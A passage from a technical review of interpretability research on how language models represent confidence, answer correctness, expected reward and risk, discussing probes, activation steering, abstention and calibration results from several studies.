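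The grading method can create the same problem. If a program marks an answer right when it contains enough expected keywords, the grade depends partly on wording, and any probe that detects the wording will seem to detect correctness. In one of their tests, more careful grading reduced the share of answers marked right from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent and changed which predictors worked.

Features of the question can be enough to predict whether a model's answer is right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over the best features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper suggests that the gain might be small because correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world, and a model need not represent that relation. The model itself produces a refusal,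 however, so its computation must contain something that leads to it.

### Probes on another model's states

If a probe only detects how hard a question is, a probe trained on a different model's states should predict correctness equally well. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained one probe on Llama's own state at the end of each question to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. Other probes made the same prediction from Qwen's or Gemma's states for the same question. They did this for each model on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

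On the full test sets, another model's states usually worked as well as the model's own. The only exception was Gemma, whose own states worked better on factual questions. However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematics problems, so a probe on Qwen's states could predict Llama's success by predicting Qwen's.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own states now gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons, but not in mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the advantage comes from retrieving facts from memory.

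The advantage is small. In a version of the test that also included the larger Qwen-3-32B, the three original models' own states raised the average AUROC on factual questions by 0.015 to 0.034. The paper's figure of about 5 per cent is this kind of gain expressed as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Together, these numbers imply that the probes on a model's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions. Using only disputed questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong prediction. The experiment is good evidence that a model's states contain some information specific to its own factual recall, but not that this information is very useful in practice.

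### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can have a high AUROC without being able to recognise a wrong answer. Suppose that half of the questions are easy, and that a model answers 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all answers, even though it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

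Xi and colleagues' probes show much of this pattern. Among answers to the same question, the probes' AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, well below the overall figures. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers was about as accurate as choosing the most common one.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) made a similar comparison early in the reasoning, using Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin trained a probe to predict correctness from the first 48 tokens of solutions to logic problems, excluding solutions that had already stated an answer. Over all solutions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written. On another 1,164 questions, those probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as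 the hidden states did, so question difficulty could account for much of the result.

Difficulty cannot explain the probe's results when it compares right and wrong solutions to the same question. The probe scored the right solution higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, though with so few pairs the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 63 to 83 per cent. A language model that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so much of this signal was available from the text alone. The test was inconclusive on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the model made too few mistakes.

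The diffusion model probes also had to compare attempts at the same problem, and they did not rely only on style. When Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", the probe distinguished passing from failing versions with an AUROC of about 0.67 to 0.69. A direction that detects failure in general does not identify which line of a program is wrong, and pushing DiffuCoder's activations in the direction of passing programs did not improve its code. It solved 14 of 30 tasks with the push, 15 without it, and 5 with a push in the opposite direction.

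### Recall, truth and consistent errors

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. The right answer, Honolulu, would also come from a learned association, so the two computations may look alike.

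To test this, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. They classed a wrong answer as driven by association if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated, meaning that the model had little stored information about the subject to rely on. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, and from errors driven by association with an AUROC of 0.69. Using the probability of the answer instead gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49, respectively.

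The sorting produces some of this contrast because it selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as right answers do. Interventions on other parts of the network gave similar results, which makes the explanation more convincing. But an AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance and well above the 0.49 for output probability, so recall accounts for much of what the probe detects, but probably not all of it.

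Errors driven by association also made up 14 per cent of answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 1 per cent for the least popular. A detector tested mainly on obscure subjects would therefore seem more reliable than it is on popular ones.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that a model repeats. It calls an error consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

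| Method | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning between samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, combined with a probe on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Consistent errors are, by definition, the same across samples, so measuring variation between samples can't detect them. The probes still detected many of these errors, but did clearly worse on them than on other errors. On SciQ, larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

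A second model helps because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. The second model reads the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's states contributes to the combined score.

### Transfer between tasks, styles and models

A probe's ranking can transfer to a new task even when its probabilities do not. This happened when Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. One possible cause of such a failure is a change in the share of right answers. Suppose that 70 per cent of answers are right in the training data and 20 per cent in the new task, while the scores of right answers, and those of wrong ones, are distributed as before. In the training data, a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, compared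 with overall odds of 7 to 3, so it multiplies the odds by

(4/1) / (7/3) = 12/7

In the new task, the overall odds of a right answer are 1 to 4. Multiplying these by 12/7 gives 3 to 7, so only 30 per cent of answers with this score are right. The AUROC remains the same. On EntityQuestions, the share of right answers also fell sharply, but the probe stayed calibrated because its scores fell too. Users cannot know in advance whether a probe will stay calibrated on a new task, so they need labelled examples from that task.

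Wording can also affect the ranking. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions in textbook style and tested them on three other styles. The AUROC fell by 0.095 on average.

Probes for correctness can transfer between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) expressed different models' states in shared coordinates, based on a common set of reference examples. A probe trained on partial solutions from one model could then predict whether another model would solve a mathematics problem. Its AUROC was 0.780, 0.038 lower than for probes trained and tested on the same model. The rule for reading correctness from these coordinates therefore seems to be partly shared between models.

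### What a score of 80 per cent means

If a probe is calibrated for a given model and kind of question, about 80 in 100 of the answers it scores at 0.80 will be right. Users should check this against observed results. In the invented table, only 28 of the 40 answers that scored 0.80 were right, or 70 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from about 55 to 82 per cent, so 40 answers are too few to show whether the score of 0.80 was too high.

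A calibrated score can still miss most errors. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right and a probe gives all 1,000 a score of 0.80, it is perfectly calibrated but identifies none of the 200 wrong ones. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme case in Qwen3-8B's solutions to hard mathematics problems. The probe was calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used only text features.

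They sorted the wrong solutions by letting the model continue from different points in each one and checking whether it ever reached the right answer. The probe gave a final score of at least 0.5 to 81 per cent of the solutions in which a single step had made success almost impossible, and to 47 per cent of those in which the model could still have succeeded from every point tested. Most solutions were right, so the overall calibration remained good.

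The score is also a weak guide to how an answer compares with others to the same question. An answer that scores 80 per cent is somewhat more likely to be right than one that scores 60, but the within-question results suggest that much of what the probe detects is whether the model can answer the question at all. The score also does not show that the model itself contains or uses an estimate of 80 per cent, because the researcher fitted the probe from outside.

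The score is most useful for deciding how to treat many similar answers. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs $10 and checking an answer costs $1. At a score of 80 per cent, the expected cost of not checking is 0.2 × $10 = $2, so checking is worthwhile. At 95 per cent it is $0.50, and the user could accept the answer. But the model may keep repeating the same mistake about a well-known subject, in which case the true chance of error at 95 per cent could be much higher than 5 per cent. The user would need graded answers about such subjects to find out.

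## Interventions on the model's confidence

A probe can accurately predict whether a model's answers are correct even if the model itself does not use an estimate of its own accuracy. Models state their confidence when asked and sometimes decline to answer. Researchers can test what these two behaviours depend on by changing the model's activations.

### Computed on request or stored in advance

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested two hypotheses about the confidence a model states in words or numbers. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model evaluates its answer only when the prompt asks for a rating. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, the model automatically evaluates its answer once it is complete, stores the result and retrieves it on request.

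The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, on trivia questions. The prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon. After the colon, the model chose a confidence class such as "Almost certain". Because attention reaches only earlier tokens, the activation at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating. If that activation contains an evaluation of the answer, the model must have computed it without being prompted to.

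### Five interventions in Gemma

The researchers derived steering directions from answers with high and low stated confidence. Adding the high-confidence direction at the line break raised the confidence rating, and adding the low-confidence direction lowered it. Steering at the next token had no effect.

In the patching experiment, the researchers first replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. The model no longer had access to its answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone recovered part of the confidence, and restoring it at the final colon recovered nearly all of it. Recovery at the colon is less informative, because the model computes the rating directly from that token's last-layer activation.

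To noise an activation, the researchers replaced it with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This disrupted the ratings somewhat, so the model relies partly on these activations.

Patching might restore the content of the answer rather than an evaluation of it, so the researchers swapped line-break activations between questions. An activation from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Swaps between answers of similar confidence had much less effect, so the activation carries information about confidence.

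Finally, they blocked attention between specific tokens. With the original prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, possibly because over a hundred tokens of instructions could also carry the information. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the same block changed about 21 per cent of ratings. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed only about 10 per cent, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token did.

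The table shows the layers where each intervention had its main effect.

| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Patching | 25 | After 30 |
| Noising | 25 | After 30 |
| Swapping | 26 | Later than at the line break |
| Blocking attention | 22–28, when reading the answer | 30–36, when reading the line break |

The line break gathers information from the answer several layers before the colon reads it, which supports cached retrieval. Most of the effects at the line break were partial, however, and the model could still have evaluated the answer on request at tokens in the instructions. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage as the main route, but not necessarily the only one. They found a similar role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small, although noising it had no effect in Magistral, where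 the written reasoning offers other routes.

### What the stored signal contains

Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activation accounted for 38 per cent. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model stores the probability it gave to its answer. But the comparison gives the activation an advantage, because it has thousands of entries and may also reflect the topic or the familiarity of the question.

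Interventions on the activation just before the answer provide stronger evidence. The model computes the first token of its answer from this activation, yet steering, patching and noising it did not affect the confidence the model later stated. A probe could still predict some of the stated confidence from it, with an R² of about 0.2. Stated confidence is therefore more than a readout of the signal that produced the answer, but it separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

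### Confidence and the decision to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence influences what it does. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. Their main measure was calibrated confidence, which is the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. GPT-4o's calibrated confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second round much better than question difficulty did. The model abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77 per cent.

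They then steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent, both averaged over layers 30 to 40. In a statistical breakdown, 67 per cent of the effect came from moving probability between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26 per cent from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence.

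This is weaker evidence for a general sense of confidence than the size of the effect suggests. The researchers built the steering direction from cases that differed in how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of abstaining, so the direction included the preference for abstaining. The breakdown has the same problem, because the probability of the abstain option almost determines whether the model chooses it.

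*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used a confidence direction that was more independent of output probabilities. Gemma 4 31B answered questions and rated its confidence without knowing that it could later withdraw its answers. Kumaran compared activations after answers with high and low ratings, and removed the part of the difference that also reflected output probabilities. Pushing activations along the remaining direction towards low confidence still made the model abstain more. Pushing them towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15 per cent of questions without intervention. This separation was not practical in Gemma 3, where the directions for rated confidence and output probabilities had a cosine similarity of about 0.80.

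Shifting a reasoning model's confidence can also affect whether it keeps checking an answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters each. They asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer and derived a direction from the high and low ratings. In Qwen 3 32B, pushing towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait" or something similar by 0.42, and pushing towards high confidence lowered it by 0.22.

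A direction based on whether the model stopped or continued changed that probability about as much as the confidence direction did, but it moved the stated rating over a range of only 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 for the confidence direction. The rating therefore seems to draw on some information that affects the decision to stop and some that affects only the rating.

### One activation, two kinds of confidence

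In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on the activation just before Gemma's first-round answer. The probes predicted stated confidence with an R² of 0.39 and calibrated confidence with an R² of 0.58. The two predictions were largely independent. The activation explained a further 0.27 of the variation in stated confidence after accounting for calibrated confidence, and a further 0.45 of the variation in calibrated confidence after accounting for stated confidence.

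Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy. They studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 attempts that were correct. One prompt asked a model only to solve a problem, and another asked only how confident it was that it could solve one. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, ridge probes predicted accuracy with an R² of up to 0.55 and stated confidence with an R² of up to 0.85. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer, so the two sets of weights were almost at right angles.

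Two probes at right angles can still give correlated readings. Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y, and one probe reads only x while the other reads only y. Their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, but if x and y tend to rise together from question to question, so do the readings. When Miao and Ungar compared differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the accuracy and confidence directions had a cosine of up to +0.26. Accuracy and confidence therefore seem weakly related in the activations, even though the best probes for them use different directions.

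With a third prompt, asking for a rating and a solution in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the activations associated with high confidence now pointed away from those associated with high accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging the chance of success. However, the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore cannot have caused the reversal, though the request to solve the problem may have.

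### Correcting stated confidence by steering

Miao and Ungar then steered models' stated confidence. The table shows the average, in per cent, under a strong downward push, no push and a strong upward push along a direction derived from mathematics problems.

| Model | Questions | Down | None | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
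| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trivia | 6.0 | 24.2 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Trivia | 10.8 | 41.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia | 52.7 | 59.2 | 64.3 |

The interventions had a large effect on Qwen's confidence in mathematics but only a small one in trivia. Miao and Ungar point out that its confidence on trivia was already high, which left less room to raise it. That cannot explain why a strong intervention to lower confidence reduced it by only 6.5 points. A direction derived from trivia questions did little better, so the weak effect is not just a failure of the mathematics direction to transfer.

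To correct overconfidence, they used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then chose the amount of steering that should make the model state that target. On mathematics problems, this reduced the expected calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The probe supplies the information about accuracy and the steering only makes the model output it, so the correction doesn't show that the model can use its own accuracy signal. A user with access to the activations could also read the probe's estimate directly. Xi and colleagues instead trained models to state a calibrated probe's estimates, so neither the probe nor steering is needed after training.

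### How a real signal can miss accuracy

Stated confidence can depend on a real internal signal and still be a poor guide to accuracy if that signal also contains something else. Suppose that

stated confidence = T + D

where T is the model's evidence that its answer is right and D is a separate readiness to commit to the answer. If T and D are independent and have variances of 1 and 3, the correlation between stated confidence and T is 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5. Pushing D up or down would change both the rating and the decision to abstain, but it would add no information about whether the answer is right.

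Kumaran tested for such a component in eight models. A model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. This result alone does not require D, because a model whose confidence reflected only T would produce the same pattern if it abstained whenever its confidence fell below a threshold.

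Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that output probabilities could predict. In the four models tested without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether its answer was correct (0.49). If the remainder had been further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both.

Activations in Gemma 4 showed a similar split. Just after the answer, probes predicted the model's later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66. The two probe directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01. The gap in AUROC is partly expected because the model itself produces the decision to abstain, as it does with refusals.

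### Why the findings seem to conflict

| Source | Model | Where the researchers looked | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, stored confidence | Gemma 3 27B | Just before the answer | Interventions do not change the later rating |
| The same | Gemma 3 27B | Just after the answer | Interventions change the rating |
| Kumaran and colleagues, abstention | Gemma 3 27B | Just before the answer, with options visible | The activation predicts the rating, and steering changes abstention |
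| Kumaran | Gemma 4 31B | Just after the answer | The decision to abstain and correctness have separate directions |
| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B | End of the prompt, before any answer | Accuracy and stated confidence have separate directions |

The two results from just before the answer differ partly because the studies used different kinds of questions. With multiple-choice questions, the model has already read every possible answer and can start to evaluate them, whereas with open trivia questions it has no answer to evaluate yet. The abstention study also steered an immediate choice, while the storage study tried to change a later rating.

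Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances without having answered, so they could not have used an evaluation stored after an answer, and the result does not contradict cached retrieval. Ratings tend to improve, though, once the model has an answer to judge. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) found that the AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics problems rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards in two proprietary models, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 in five open ones.

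The confidence a model expresses also depends on the form of the question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, or a decision to answer or pass. The correlations between these three measures were only −0.07 to 0.25, partly because 87 per cent of the numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate. A direction derived from one format may therefore not describe the confidence that a model expresses in another. Cheng and colleagues' larger models were more consistent, and the direction they used worked across three formats.

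Which of two confidence measures does better can depend on the score used to compare them. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every measure, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement between repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070). But stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy and was only about half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

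### Signals that move in different directions

If all measures of confidence reflect a single belief, new information should move them together. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this by tracking four measures through the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, and a simulated user then replied in different ways. The table shows the average change in each measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Tran trained the probe to predict correctness from the first answers, then kept it fixed. The last column is the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

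| User's reply | Stated confidence | Probability of the answer's tokens | Probe | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and suggests a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user gave the right answer, the model's accuracy rose to 84.5 per cent, but its stated confidence fell. When the user only asked again, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Tran concludes that in this model the probe's score tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

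The rise on answers that stayed wrong also appeared for questions outside the probe's training data in Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold up in four other models. The disagreement between measures was more general than this rise. Tran did not intervene on the activations, so the probe's direction may not affect whether a model keeps its answer.

### First-order and second-order confidence

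Research on humans offers two accounts of how confidence signals arise. In a first-order account, the evidence that drives a choice also determines confidence in it. The monkey neurons that carried both a decision and the confidence in it fit this account. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the choice, so a person can give an answer and then realise it was wrong.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues applied this distinction to language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). They treat the probabilities of the answer's tokens as the first-order signal. If a model always picks the most probable token, they argue, that signal always favours the chosen answer and cannot reveal an error. This is too strict for questions with many possible answers. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the probabilities alone show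 that its first choice is probably wrong. But they give no reason to prefer another answer, so correcting an error is better evidence of a second process than detecting one.

Gemma 3 27B showed both abilities to a limited extent. It answered 75.5 per cent of about 7,200 trivia questions correctly. When it then judged its own answers, it accepted 98 per cent of the right ones but also 68 per cent of the wrong ones. Token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.48), but the confidence it had stated earlier did (0.74). On a second attempt, its accuracy rose to 79.2 per cent, although it again always picked the most probable token. The activation at the line break after the answer weakly predicted which changed answers would be right (AUROC 0.61).

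These results favour a second-order account of stated confidence, with two reservations. Token probabilities are only a proxy for the evidence behind an answer, and the activations may contain evidence that the probabilities don't reflect. The second prompt also gives the model new context, including its first answer, so the correction may come partly from that context rather than from an evaluation the model had already stored.

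Confidence that doesn't match accuracy may still reflect a real internal signal. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) cites work by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed how consistent their judgements were more closely than how accurate they were. A person who makes the same mistake every time can therefore be confident because their judgements are consistent, and so can a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

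## Studies of expected reward, risk and preference

Confidence studies mostly concern how likely a finished answer is to be right. When a model writes out its reasoning, its chance of success can also change at each step. Researchers have looked inside models for representations of this chance and of other quantities that matter to decisions: how risky an option is, how much an outcome is worth and how severe a harm would be.

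### The value of a partial answer

The value of a partial answer is the chance that the model will end with a right answer if it continues from that point. To estimate it, researchers let the model continue many times from the same point and count the successes. The prediction error of a step is the change in value that the step brings:

prediction error = value after the step − value before the step

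Suppose three pens cost $2, and a model has to work out the price of 12 pens with a 10 per cent discount. The right answer is $7.20. The values below are invented.

| What the model writes | Value afterwards | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 | – |
| Twelve pens are four groups of three | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Four groups cost $8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Ten per cent of $8 is $0.08 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
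| The price is $7.92 | 0 | −0.2 |

The value is lowest at the end, but the prediction error is most negative at the third step, where the model makes its mistake. The four prediction errors add up to −0.6, the final result of 0 minus the starting value of 0.6.

### Value units

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small nonlinear probe to predict value from the hidden state at one layer. They then removed the entries of the hidden state on which the probe put the smallest weights. The probe's AUROC hardly fell even when less than 1 per cent of the entries remained. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden state has 3,584 entries, 1 per cent is about 36. The paper calls the remaining entries "value neurons".

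Before a model began its answer, its value units predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. A linear probe on the full hidden state scored 0.60, verbal confidence 0.52 and question length 0.62. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value units on both sets. The comparison also favours the value units, because Xu and colleagues reported the units' score at the best level of pruning. At the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

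The pruning shows that a few units are enough to predict value, but other units may carry the same information. The AUROC would stay just as flat if many different groups of 36 units carried it.

### Setting value units to zero

To test whether the units contribute to the model's accuracy, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer at a time. They used a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This model normally solves 75.2 per cent of the problems in MATH500. The table shows the percentage it solved with the units set to zero.

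| Units set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value units | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 |
| Random units | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Units chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| Units with the largest weights | 74.6 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Units chosen by Wanda, which combines weights and activations | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

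The value units matter much more than random ones. Four further controls in layer 2 targeted unusually large activations and other components known to have outsized effects, and left accuracy between 65.8 and 76.0 per cent. Xu and colleagues still describe their evidence as preliminary, because a probe trained on different sample answers might select different units, and the selected units may overlap with those that have large activations. The four controls do not settle the question of overlap, since they covered only layer 2 and the largest drop was in layer 5.

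Large activations are a problem because zeroing them does more than remove information about value. Suppose a unit's activation varies between 49 and 51 depending on the chance of success. Replacing it with its average of 50 would remove that information. Setting it to zero also shifts it by about 50 and, through layer normalisation, rescales every other entry. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such interventions can push activations outside their normal range, though its own main contrast held whether it used zeros, averages or activations from another input. Repeating the value-unit experiment with averages would show whether its result depends on using zeros.

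Deleting the layer 2 units also reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent and on science reasoning from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy changed by only +3.6 and −3.0 points. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the units are specific to reward, but the length of the answers could also explain the difference. If the damage made 2 per cent of reasoning steps fail, a 35-step solution would succeed 49 per cent of the time (0.98³⁵), which matches the drop on MATH500, while a one-step answer would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

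A more specific test would be to raise or lower the value units' activity within its normal range. If the model uses this activity to estimate its progress, lowering it should make the model check its work or change its approach. Xu and colleagues suggest this kind of steering as a next step.

### "Dopamine" units and the comparison with the brain

To study prediction errors, the researchers split answers into paragraphs and estimated the value after each one from repeated continuations. They trained a probe to predict the change in value from the paragraph's average activations. A small share of the units was again enough for this prediction, and the researchers called these units "dopamine neurons". One unit in layer 5 peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made an error, though the published curves are selected examples.

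Predicted and estimated errors were modestly correlated. Averaged over all layers of the 7B model, their rank correlation was 0.28 for paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, which in the pen example would include only the third step. With a cutoff of 0.1, the correlation was 0.15.

Even a weak signal can help choose between steps. The researchers generated four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for random choices and 67.3 per cent when the model judged its own candidates. This shows that an outside program can use the signal, but it doesn't show that the model itself responds to it.

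The comparison with the brain applies to what the signals predict, but not to their effects. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* reports that neurons in the monkey cingulate cortex and caudate encode the values of choices. Midbrain dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. Activating dopamine neurons makes rats learn, but a language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so its "dopamine" units cannot make it learn at that point. Dopamine neurons are also a chemically distinct type of cell, while the units are whichever entries a probe weighted most. Xu and colleagues likewise limit the analogy to the quantities that the units predict.

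Value units seem to exist before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and the version trained by reinforcement learning shared about 16 of their top 36 units, where chance would give fewer than one. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. Models were rewarded and punished in a maze with no emotional associations, and the vector derived from rewarded paths pointed in nearly the opposite direction to the one derived from punished paths. Steering with the punishment vector produced refusals, uncertainty and excessive backtracking on unrelated tasks, even in models with no exposure to the maze. The paper interprets the axis as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and does not claim that models experience anything.

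### Risk as a probability and a loss

Risk adds the size of a loss to the chance that it occurs. The simplest estimate is their product:

expected loss = probability of the loss × size of the loss

A 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $200 both have an expected loss of $100, so a probe for risk should give them the same score. A probe that detects only probability would score the 50 per cent chance higher, and one that detects only the amount would score the $1,000 loss higher.

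Probes can recover the size of written numbers from a model's activations, and therefore probably the size of a stated loss, but there is almost no work on how models encode a probability described in text. No published study appears to have varied the probability and the loss independently and then looked for their product in the activations.

An estimate of risk also differs from an attitude to it. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes attitude with a utility function u, which converts an amount of money into its worth to the decision-maker. Offered a choice between a sure $36 and a 50 per cent chance of $100, a decision-maker with u(x) = x values the gamble at 50 and the sure amount at 36, and so gambles. Another with u(x) = √x agrees on the odds and the amounts but takes the sure $36, because the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the sure amount 6. A change in a model's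 choices therefore does not show that its estimate of the risk has changed.

### Steering risky choices

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) measured the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with 3,000 choices between gambles. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, but the probabilities varied. After each choice, the researchers kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a random one, so gambles the model preferred tended to stay in the sequence longer. They then fitted a linear model to predict these preferences from Gemma's activations as it judged how attractive each gamble was, and used the linear model's weights as a steering vector.

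In tests on four other choices, such as $3,000 for certain against an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, adding the vector made Gemma choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector based on the sure amounts that Gemma treated as equal in value to each gamble also shifted its choices, while one based on the difference between words for risk and words for safety had little effect.

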